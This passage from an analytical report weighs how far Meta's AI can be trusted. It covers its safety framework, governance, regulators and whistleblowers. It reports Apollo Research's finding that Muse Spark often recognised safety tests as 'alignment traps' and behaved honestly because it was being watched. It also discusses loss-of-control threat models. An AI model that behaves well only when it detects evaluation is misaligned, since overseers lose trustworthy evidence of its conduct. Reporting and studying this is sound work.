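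Zuckerberg also promises that users' agents will keep their information private, much as encryption does on WhatsApp. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). Within weeks of that report, an outside researcher had found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's machine. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) says the researcher reported it through Meta's scheme for paying people who find such flaws, and that Meta strengthened its safety warning. Any such flaw is more serious in an agent that handles someone's health, money and messages, though one flaw doesn't make Muse worse than its rivals, and the scheme worked as intended.

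#### Can a balance of power prevent loss of control?

On 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI, Wang posted his warning that humanity might lose control. He wrote that AI models "are clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) also quotes him as finding it hard to imagine people controlling AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He criticised industry colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable, and said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

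Wang and Zuckerberg both say they want people to keep control, but Zuckerberg's remedy of spreading AI more widely doesn't address the danger Wang describes. Zuckerberg is mainly worried about who will hold the power that AI gives, while Wang is worried that nobody will be able to control the AI, in which case spreading it could make matters worse. Zuckerberg could answer that many AIs with different owners would keep one another in check. That might work if the owners could still control their own systems, but Wang doubts they could.

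In a later post, Wang said he was proud of what he and Zuckerberg had done on safety. He pointed out that Zuckerberg had asked all labs, including Meta, to use "the vast majority of compute" to serve people and customers. Only the rest would go towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. This does address the danger, but even a tenth of Meta's capital spending for 2026 would be at least $13.5 billion. The request also suits a company whose business is serving billions of users, and nobody can hold Meta to it.

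### Meta's safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which AI risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Meta published its first in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which Meta defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems, with no feasible way to regain it.

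Meta follows four main steps:

1. Staff and outside experts write threat scenarios, such as a small group with little training carrying out the complex laboratory work for a known biological weapon.
2. Staff test the model, usually without its safeguards, for the abilities each scenario would require.
3. Wang, as chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk, whom he supervises, assign the model a risk level.
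4. Staff add safeguards and test again. Wang or the director then approves the release, or asks for more tests or safeguards.

The table shows the three risk levels and how Meta changed its response to them.

| Risk level | What puts a model there now | Response in 2025 | Response since April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce that risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
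| High | Releasing it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Release | Deploy |

In an earlier version, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical level and the company could not mitigate the risk. The new wording is softer, but Meta still says it will continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so it would have to pause development of a model that failed this test. The new version is also stricter in one respect, because a model now reaches the high level if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas before it had to "uniquely enable" one.

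The larger weakness is that Meta's own executives decide whether a model has passed. For models rated critical, the most dangerous level, Meta promises to protect the weights from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets it weigh security against cost.

#### How demanding the tests are

Some of the thresholds are numbers, so outsiders can judge them. For cyberattacks, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and moves on to harder tests. If a model's chance of solving a challenge in one attempt is p, then

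chance of at least one success in ten attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

If the attempts are independent and the challenges equally hard, this reaches 75% when p is only about 13%. The rule is therefore cautious, because a model that fails most of its attempts will still trigger further testing.

Meta's example for biological weapons is less reassuring. On a set of dangerous questions, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use tricks to get round its safeguards. If that means each trick may succeed 60% of the time, three independent attempts would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of producing at least one unsafe answer. The wording could also mean that the model must withstand every trick on 40% of the questions, which would be much stricter. One unsafe answer is also far from a working weapon, and Meta says it may raise the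 threshold for riskier models.

To assess loss-of-control risk, Meta first checks whether a model can reliably complete programming tasks that take a professional two hours or more. A model that passes faces harder tests, including one of whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer improving Meta's AI. If Wang is right that AI will soon be able to automate all AI research, Meta's models should pass that test too. He would then have to help decide whether they posed a high or critical risk, which would be the framework's first serious trial.

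#### Who decides

Wang runs the division that builds the models and has the final say on releasing them, so he has a reason to find a model safe enough, especially after Meta has spent so much on it. Reports that staff have broken the framework would also go to Wang, the director and Meta's internal governance team. The board generally oversees product and regulatory compliance, but the framework doesn't give anyone outside Meta the power to block a release. Zuckerberg has no formal part in the procedure, though as chief executive he can overrule or replace Wang.

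#### What Meta published about the Muse models

Meta has published much more about the Muse models than the 2025 framework required. On the day it launched Muse Spark, it wrote in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the model lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch, gives the full results and concludes that the remaining risk was acceptable. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the same risk ratings. In July, Meta released the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which is over 100 pages long.

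Meta also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had found a version of Muse Spark close to the released one recognised tests more often than any other model the group had observed. The model often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Such a model may behave worse when it does not recognise a test, so its good results on honesty tests are weaker evidence of honesty. The new framework lists this possibility as a threat scenario. Meta deserves some credit for publishing a finding that casts doubt on its own tests.

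When Meta released Muse Wonder, it published a shorter model card and promised a full report "soon". *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but rated the risk as moderate or lower once they were in place. The safety of the release therefore depends on the safeguards, and outsiders could not check much of the evidence for them at launch.

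#### How outside assessors rate Meta

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Meta fourth of nine companies in July 2026, up from sixth. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven outside experts graded each company's practices from A+ to F. The table compares Meta with Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade.

| Area | Meta | Anthropic |
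| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | D+ | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | C- | B- |
| Risk assessment | D+ | C+ |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | D+ | B+ |
| Current harms | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | D+ |

The institute praised Meta for giving more detail about risks in its new framework. It recommended measurable thresholds and a way to audit compliance. It also listed Meta, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among the companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

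The grades are informed opinions rather than measurements, and the institute is not neutral. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks partly for disagreeing with the institute. Meta's F for existential safety does little to set it apart, because five other companies got the same grade. The assessors stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the index does not cover Muse Wonder.

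### Who could overrule Zuckerberg

#### Directors

Under Delaware law, Meta's board can cancel a product or dismiss the chief executive. But Zuckerberg could respond by removing the directors, using the same written procedure with which he approved the Class C shares, so the board could overrule him only until he replaced it. Directors have more influence when he needs independent approval for a deal for legal reasons. In the 2026 talks over the Class C plan, for instance, a committee of three directors got him to accept far fewer new shares than he had first requested, but he doesn't need independent approval to release an AI model.

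The May 2026 election shows that a director with Zuckerberg's support can keep his seat even when most of the other votes go against him. John Elkann, who had missed up to 30% of the board's and his committees' meetings the year before, won 82.7% of the votes. *Meta AGM Results*, a post in the newsletter Mr. CorpGov, finds that he won only 44.6% when Zuckerberg's votes are excluded.

#### Shareholders

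Official results understate how many outside shareholders disagree with Zuckerberg. Suppose a founder holds 61% of the votes and opposes a proposal that gets 26%. The other shareholders have 39% of the votes, so 26/39, or two thirds, of their votes supported the proposal. In general, if a proposal gets a fraction t of the votes cast, and the founder casts a fraction s of them against it, then

support among the other votes = t / (1 − s).

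This example assumes that everyone votes. In practice many small shareholders don't, so the founder has a larger share of the votes cast than of all votes. At the meeting on 27 May 2026, Zuckerberg's 61% of all votes amounted to 69% of those cast on a proposal for one vote per share. The proposal got 26.5% of the votes cast, so about 85% of the other votes supported it (0.265 / 0.311), well above two thirds.

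The official results below come from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and the adjusted ones from *Meta AGM Results*.

| Proposal | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly vote on executives' pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results for each class of shares | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
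| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

The adjusted figures assume that Zuckerberg voted all his shares as the board recommended. Outsiders have to estimate because Meta doesn't publish results by share class. Boardroom Alpha, a firm that tracks company filings, lists the Illinois state treasurer among those asking Meta to publish them. Even if every uncast outside vote counted as opposition, about 60% of outside votes would still have supported the equal voting proposal.

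Outside shareholders have wanted equal votes for years. The proposal's sponsors put outside support at 84% in 2024, in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from PRI, a network of responsible investors. *PRE-declaration* (2026), by the British pension investor Railpen, estimates that independent shareholders probably also backed two proposals on the share structure in 2025. Even if the 2026 proposal had passed, it would only have asked the board to phase in equal votes, perhaps over seven years.

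The AI proposals, by contrast, would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. About two thirds of the other votes went against the report on AI data, and almost four fifths went against the chatbot assessment. Investors may have thought the reports would achieve little, or they may have agreed with Meta's plans. Equal voting would make Zuckerberg answerable to investors who want more say over his pay and power, but in 2026 they were not asking for much more caution on AI. The ballot included no proposal about China.

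#### Courts

Shareholders can also sue directors on Meta's behalf. In one such case in Delaware, they sought about $8 billion from Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders, whom they accused of letting the company violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The claim included the $5 billion penalty that Meta paid the FTC in 2019. The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the defendants settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. The terms became public that November. The settlement was for $190 million, about 2.4% of what the shareholders had sought. The money was for Meta because the company is the injured party in such a suit.

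To win a case like this, shareholders must usually prove that directors acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly ignoring signs that the company was breaking the law. A decision to release a risky but lawful model would be hard to challenge. Courts can force Meta to act when it has broken the law, as the New Mexico judge did when he ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram. But they normally intervene after the harm has happened, which is of little use against the catastrophes that Meta's framework is meant to prevent.

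#### Regulators

The FTC has already limited Zuckerberg's authority once. Its 2019 settlement made Meta create an independent privacy committee on its board, whose members Zuckerberg can't dismiss by himself. He must also certify regularly that Meta is complying with the privacy programme, and he could face personal penalties for a false certification. The order covers privacy, so it could affect how Meta uses people's data in AI but not whether it releases a model that helps make weapons. It shows that a regulator can limit a founder's control by putting conditions on the company.

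The US government can also act much faster. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. The department used export controls and cited national security. It could presumably do the same to a Meta model regardless of Zuckerberg's votes. But such an order depends on the judgement of the officials in power and might not address the risks that worry Meta's staff.

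#### AI laws

Most of what AI companies do about catastrophic risk has been voluntary. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that this system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. Three laws now make parts of it compulsory for companies as large as Meta:

| | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
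| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties for general AI models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
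| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue |
| Can officials withdraw a model? | Not under the act | Not under the act | Yes, within the EU |

The California act requires large developers, including Meta, to follow the frameworks they publish. If Wang approved a model that had failed Meta's own tests, the state attorney general could sue the company. But Meta writes its own framework and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The change from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations" would have been lawful under those terms.

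The act also requires a summary of a new model's risk assessment by the day the model is released. Meta published its full report on Muse Spark after the release, but its launch-day post may have been enough, since the act does not require full results. The fines are tiny for Meta, which averaged more than $1 million of revenue every three minutes in 2025.

The EU has much stronger powers. The largest fine would be about $6 billion, based on Meta's 2025 revenue, and the European Commission can restrict a dangerous model or order its withdrawal from the European market. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the act. Joel Kaplan, who runs Meta's global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Meta must still obey the act. But if it decided not to offer a model in Europe, the Commission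 would have little power over what it released elsewhere.

#### Staff who leave

Meta's researchers can't order the company to do anything, but it needs them, and rival labs are eager to hire them. If many left over a safety decision, their departure could delay a model. A few departures would matter less, since Meta can afford to replace people and would keep the model weights and computers.

Staff with safety concerns can also report them internally. Meta says in its framework that it is developing a procedure for confidential and anonymous reports, with protection against retaliation. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Employees who have seen this may doubt the promise of protection. Safety researchers could still go to California's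 attorney general, who could seek a fine under the state's AI act but could not use the act to take a model off the market.

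## How far the accounts bear on trust in Meta's AI

How much it matters that nobody can easily overrule Zuckerberg depends on how far people can trust him and his executives. "Trust" covers at least four questions here, and the former employees' accounts help much more with some than with others:

1. Would Meta's leaders disclose bad findings about their AI?
2. Would they accept harm to other people for the sake of growth?
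3. Can anyone correct them when they are wrong?
4. Would they seize power if AI allowed it?

### Which accounts bear on which question

The accounts are most useful for judging how openly Meta discloses what it knows. Haugen and Béjar described findings about harm that Meta kept from the public, Sattizahn and Savage described research that it cut or prevented, and the New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about children's safety. Wynn-Williams's evidence concerns what executives told Congress about China, so it bears on their candour but not on how they treat research. Sattizahn wrote that Meta's answers about virtual reality followed a "PR playbook" he had seen it use many times in more than six years there. Meta's record of disclosure on AI is mixed. It did not tell the public that it had trained Llama on pirated books, but it did publish Apollo Research's finding that Muse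 Spark often recognised safety tests.

Haugen, Béjar and Wynn-Williams all offer evidence on harm and growth. Much of the harm that Haugen and Béjar described was gradual and disputed, so executives could doubt it was happening. Wynn-Williams's accounts of Myanmar and of the plan to give users' data to China are graver, because lives were at stake, and closer to the dangers people fear from AI. But she describes a failure to act in Myanmar, and nobody has shown that Meta carried out the China plan. No witness describes a leader releasing a product he knew could kill large numbers of people.

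Two whistleblowers addressed whether anyone can correct Meta's leaders. According to NPR, Béjar testified that only Zuckerberg could have changed the company's culture, and that he didn't. The Observer's *Facebook whistleblower to testify to MPs and peers* reports that Haugen told a British newspaper in 2021 that Zuckerberg "has all the control" and "has no oversight". His voting majority supports her claim about control.

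But Haugen has since given evidence that outside pressure can work. She told El País in June 2026 that for about two years after her disclosure, Meta "seemed" to have got the message, hired many safety staff and built new systems. She thinks this ended when Elon Musk dismissed the safety staff at X, formerly Twitter, without consequences, and other companies did the same. If she is right, outsiders can correct Meta, but only while ignoring them harms the company. Sattizahn and Savage say that lawyers were restricting their research during the same period. Both accounts could be true, because Meta could have introduced visible safety tools while lawyers prevented studies without the public knowing.

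In an August 2026 essay quoted in Bernoff's *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”*, Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This would go further than the April framework, which leaves those decisions to Wang and a director he supervises. But a promise to "review" releases doesn't clearly give the independent directors the power to stop them, and they would still owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes. Bernoff dismisses the plan because, he says, Meta has created independent boards before and ignored their recommendations. That is too sweeping, since Meta accepted many of the Oversight Board's recommendations on cross-check, although it had also given that board a misleading answer.

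The accounts contain no direct evidence on whether Meta's leaders would seize power, and none of the six main witnesses describes Zuckerberg planning to control a government. He has worked hard to keep control of his own company, but many founders want that. If anything, Project Aldrin suggests that he would submit to a government's demands to enter its market. His past conduct is weak evidence either way, because courts, rivals and regulators have always been able to punish him, and he might act differently if they couldn't.

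Zuckerberg's own statements don't settle whether he wants absolute power. He wrote in the same essay that hoping for a benevolent absolute power "has not led to safe or positive outcomes", but someone who wanted such power could easily write the same thing. Outsiders can judge his opportunity to seize power better than his motives. If Meta developed AI powerful enough to make this possible, fewer people inside the company could stop him than at a firm where the board could dismiss the chief executive.

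### Arguments for carrying the record over to AI

Bernoff makes the simplest version of the argument, that people should not believe Zuckerberg's promises about superintelligence because he has a history of utopian statements about technology while Meta behaves in antisocial ways. He also suggests a commercial motive, since companies tend to favour openness when they are behind in a technology and restrict access when they are ahead. Meta's conduct fits this only loosely, because it had withheld the weights of Muse Spark four months before he wrote, when by his own ranking it was still well behind.

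The continuity of leadership is a better reason to think the accounts bear on trust in Meta's AI. Béjar blamed a culture that Zuckerberg had created, and Zuckerberg set up the AI division himself. In October 2026 Haugen told Connor, in *Facebook whistleblower*, that Zuckerberg is not "evil" but works under "historically unique conditions", and that he will keep making bad decisions unless society changes those conditions.

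Haugen's explanation of the harm also applies to some AI products. In 2021 she said that "no one at Facebook is malevolent" but "the incentives are misaligned", because the company earns more when people consume more content (Fortune, 2021). A companion chatbot that people find hard to leave could create a similar conflict between revenue and users' well-being. She told El País that AI friends are designed to keep users isolated and on the system, and that "many of the same problems" will recur if public debate ignores them. Her example was Character.AI, which Meta does not run.

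Haugen's evidence on engagement is a better guide to how Meta will run its chatbots than to how it will handle dangerous scientific knowledge. Angry posts and flirtatious chatbots can both raise engagement, but Meta would gain nothing if a customer used its model to make a biological weapon. With the catastrophic risks in its safety framework, Meta would instead be tempted to save time and money on testing, or to release a model before a rival does.

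Officials have also compared chatbots with social media. In an August 2025 letter to AI companies, which the South Carolina Attorney General published, 44 attorneys general cited Meta's chatbot rules as a bad decision about children and AI, writing that "Meta got it wrong." They said social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs acted too slowly, and added, "Lesson learned." Their criticism of the chatbot rules is stronger than an argument from character, because Meta had already made that decision about AI.

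Wynn-Williams connects her accusations to AI through national security. She told the Senate that the US was in a "high-stakes AI arms race against China" and that Meta's executives had lied about their dealings there, according to Fortune (2025). Even if they did lie, that wouldn't show that Meta's AI helped China, and her specific claims about Llama were the weakest part of her testimony.

### Arguments against

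#### Different people, different products

Meta has often answered its critics, including Haugen and Wynn-Williams, by saying their knowledge is old or too narrow. This reply is more persuasive about AI than about social media, since none of the six main witnesses worked on the Muse models. But Zuckerberg, Kaplan and Bosworth, who appear in the accounts, were still at Meta when it began its superintelligence work.

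Outsiders can test a released AI model more easily than they can study Instagram. In her 2021 Senate statement, Haugen said that only Facebook could "look under the hood", and that while it operated in the dark it was "accountable to no one". Each Instagram user sees a different feed, so outsiders struggle to measure its overall effect on people. Anyone with access to a released AI model can question it directly, as the *Wall Street Journal* did with Meta's chatbots, and can do so thousands of times. Meta would therefore find it harder to hide a fault in a released model than to hide a survey of teenagers. It could still hide what it learned from models it never released, or from tests run with the safeguards removed.

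#### Grievances, books and lawsuits

Meta dismissed both Wynn-Williams and Attaullah Baig, the former WhatsApp security chief. Both are suing the company, and Wynn-Williams has a bestselling book. Haugen consulted on *The Social Reckoning*, a feature film about her disclosures released in October 2026. Such interests give a witness a reason to exaggerate, but Haugen handed over her documents five years before the film came out.

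Speaking out can also be expensive. Wilkins reports that Wynn-Williams, who faces Meta's claims for damages, wrote in November that she was "scared" of ending up "crushed and bankrupted". That risk makes money a less convincing explanation for what she did, but it doesn't prove that she is right, because a grievance might make someone willing to take it. Her motive also matters far less where her evidence is emails that other people wrote.

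#### A very large workforce

Zuckerberg replied to Haugen in 2021 that most of Meta's staff would not recognise her picture of the company, according to McGregor. A large company will always have some employees who strongly disagree with its leaders. TIME reported that Meta had more than 58,000 employees when Haugen decided to act. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one employee in 10,000 would publicly accuse any employer of serious wrongdoing, whatever it had done. The chance that Meta would produce at least one such critic is

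1 − (1 − 0.0001)^58,000 ≈ 99.7%,

and the expected number is about six. So the mere existence of a few whistleblowers should hardly change anyone's opinion of Meta.

Discontent may influence which slides an employee copies, but it doesn't explain what they contain, because colleagues wrote them. TIME asked why it had taken so long for anyone to do what Haugen did, given how many other employees could open the same files. Haugen's answer is that most leakers stay anonymous. She told El País that there are 100 of them for every person like her, though that number is a figure of speech.

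#### More research, more to leak

In his 2021 post, reproduced as *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg also objected to critics attacking Meta for studying its effects on the world. He wrote that such attacks tell organisations "it's safer not to look at all". He is right about the incentive, because a company that never surveys teenagers has no embarrassing results to leak and may look better than one that surveys them.

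*Nobody Can See Into Facebook* (Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, 2021) offers the reply that Meta's researchers had signed nondisclosure agreements, and that without Haugen the public might never have learned about the problems they found. A company deserves credit for research if it acts on the findings or lets others see them. If Sattizahn and Savage are right, Meta then followed the incentive Zuckerberg had warned about and did less of this research.

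His defence is also harder to apply to AI, because Meta has published little research on the largest risks. The Future of Life Institute counts nine such publications from Meta between 2023 and May 2026, against 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. The count does not measure quality and leaves out the safety reports that come with new models, where Meta has improved. Even so, it does not suggest that Meta looks worse than these rivals only because it studies AI risks more.

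### How much should several accounts change one's mind?

A simple probability calculation shows why the number of witnesses matters less than where they got their information. Its figures are illustrative and are not estimates about Meta.

Suppose the charge is that Meta's leaders hide serious findings about social media, and a reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that it is true. The odds are then 30 to 70, or 3/7. A former employee gives an account that is three times likelier if the charge is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, says to multiply the odds by three:

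new odds = 3/7 × 3 = 9/7

new probability = 9 / (9 + 7) ≈ 56%.

Two more accounts of the same strength would each triple the odds again, but only if the witnesses are independent. If all three witnesses rely on the same documents, the second and third accounts add almost nothing once the reader knows what the documents say.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the charge is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
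| No account | 1 | 30% |
| One account | 3 | 56% |
| Three accounts based on the same documents | 3 | 56% |
| Three partly independent accounts | 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 | 74% |
| Three independent accounts | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 92% |

A witness's motives affect the multiplier. A multiplier of three could mean that the person would give this account 30% of the time if the charge were true and 10% of the time if it were false. If a grievance or a book contract raised that 10% to 20%, the multiplier would fall to 1.5 and the probability that the charge is true would fall to 39%.

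Getting from social media to AI takes another step. Suppose that leaders who hid findings about social media have a 60% chance of hiding them about AI, and that leaders who didn't have a 20% chance. If p is the probability that the first charge is true, then

chance that they hide findings about AI = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

The estimate is 32% with no accounts and 57% with three independent accounts. Even complete certainty about social media could not raise it above 60%. Someone who thinks the social media record carries over more strongly to AI would set that limit higher, and the choice of limit soon affects the estimate more than another former Instagram employee's account would. Evidence about AI decisions, such as the internal messages on chatbots, does not require an inference from social media to AI.

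### How independent are the witnesses?

Nieman Lab noted in October 2021 that the flood of stories about Facebook rested in one way or another on Haugen's documents, which at least 17 news organisations had. Fortune (2021) reported that some had also gone to the attorneys general of California, Vermont, Tennessee, Massachusetts and Nebraska. California later helped lead the states' case in Oakland. Families also sued, after her evidence had helped many parents "connect the dots", according to Pascual (2026) in *Frances Haugen*. The articles, the hearings and the filing of the lawsuits are therefore not fully separate accounts, because they rest partly on the same slides.

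The trials added new evidence. New Mexico ran its own undercover investigation, and the plaintiffs obtained internal files that Haugen never had, including those on Project Mercury. The verdicts also came after Meta had presented its defence, so they are stronger evidence than another article about the slides.

Béjar's account is fairly independent of Haugen's because he relied on his own team's survey, his emails and years of meetings with Zuckerberg. Sophie Zhang's is too, because she spoke publicly about fake accounts months before Haugen's documents appeared, though her subject was political manipulation.

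Sattizahn and Savage are less independent of each other. They made their disclosure as part of one group, with help from the nonprofit that had represented Haugen. In answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Savage rebuts the same Meta statement about the interview in Germany as Sattizahn does, using much the same reading of privacy law. Each has firsthand knowledge of different studies, so their accounts together are stronger evidence than one witness's would be, but weaker than those of two independent witnesses.

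Wynn-Williams worked in a different department from the other whistleblowers, mostly in earlier years, and had different documents. Her account is therefore independent of theirs, but it supports a different allegation. Evidence that Meta planned to censor posts in China only slightly raises the probability that it suppressed research on teenagers. It better supports the broader claim that Meta's leaders mislead outsiders when the truth would hurt the company.

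Haugen, Béjar and the virtual reality researchers are perhaps three partly independent groups of witnesses to the claim that Meta hid or limited research on harm, and court files add to their evidence. The claims about China come from essentially one witness, supported by documents that others wrote. The best evidence on AI comes from internal messages and rules that employees wrote for other purposes, not from any of the six.

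Social Media Today cites a survey in which 48% of respondents said they did not trust Meta with their data, and doubts that many people will give its AI more data. That may be a good forecast of how well Muse will sell. But people form such opinions partly from news about the whistleblowers, so the survey adds little evidence about whether the whistleblowers are right.

### Is Meta different or only better documented?

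Haugen says that nothing is "intrinsically special" about Facebook. In her interview with Connor, she called it the first company to sell an intangible, personalised product on such a scale, before society had developed ways to test such a product. If that is right, other AI developers under similar pressure may behave similarly, and Meta's record is partly a warning about them too.

The Los Angeles trial supports this view. The court examined the conduct of YouTube, which Google owns, as closely as Meta's, on much the same accusations. The jury found against both companies, though YouTube owed a smaller share of the compensation.

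Like Meta, its main American rivals have weakened their promises to pause development, and Axios reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called all these changes "moving the goalposts". The institute lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, but not Meta, as companies whose reassuring public messages don't match their conduct. It also reports that reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

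Several of these companies have had disputes with their staff. In 2024 OpenAI faced resignations over safety and a public row about contracts under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised it. In January 2026 OpenAI cited sexual discrimination when it dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. An engineer at Google DeepMind says the company forced him out for protesting against its military work, which Google denies. The institute found no public report of retaliation at Anthropic since mid-2025. But Anthropic is much younger than Meta and has not had internal files exposed by years of lawsuits over children's safety, so the lack of reports is only modest evidence in its favour.

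The institute's scores for written whistleblowing policies show where Meta does differ. Each score is out of 10.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Says that non-disparagement contracts can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Protects staff who go to the media when other channels fail | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Has a separate channel for complaints about top executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
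| Covers concerns specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Trains staff in how to report concerns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A zero may just mean that the institute found no information, and a good policy doesn't guarantee good treatment. Overall, Meta is not far behind, and it is far ahead of xAI, which scored 1.0, and DeepSeek, which scored zero. But Meta's zero on non-disparagement contracts matches its conduct, since it has spent almost two years enforcing one against Wynn-Williams. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly gave up such clauses in its severance agreements.

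The other clear difference is who controls the company. Anthropic has a trust whose members own no stake in it and can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Neither arrangement has been tested in a case where safety would cost the company a lot of money, and insiders could still find ways around them. But both give someone other than the chief executive a formal power that nobody has at Meta. Like Meta, xAI depends heavily on one man, because it now belongs to SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs.

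In October 2026 Haugen said that helping whistleblowers is the best hope of reining in AI, according to WKNO's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026). More disclosures from other companies would also make the comparison with Meta fairer, because outsiders now know what Meta's staff wrote to one another about chatbots and children but have no similar record for most of its rivals.
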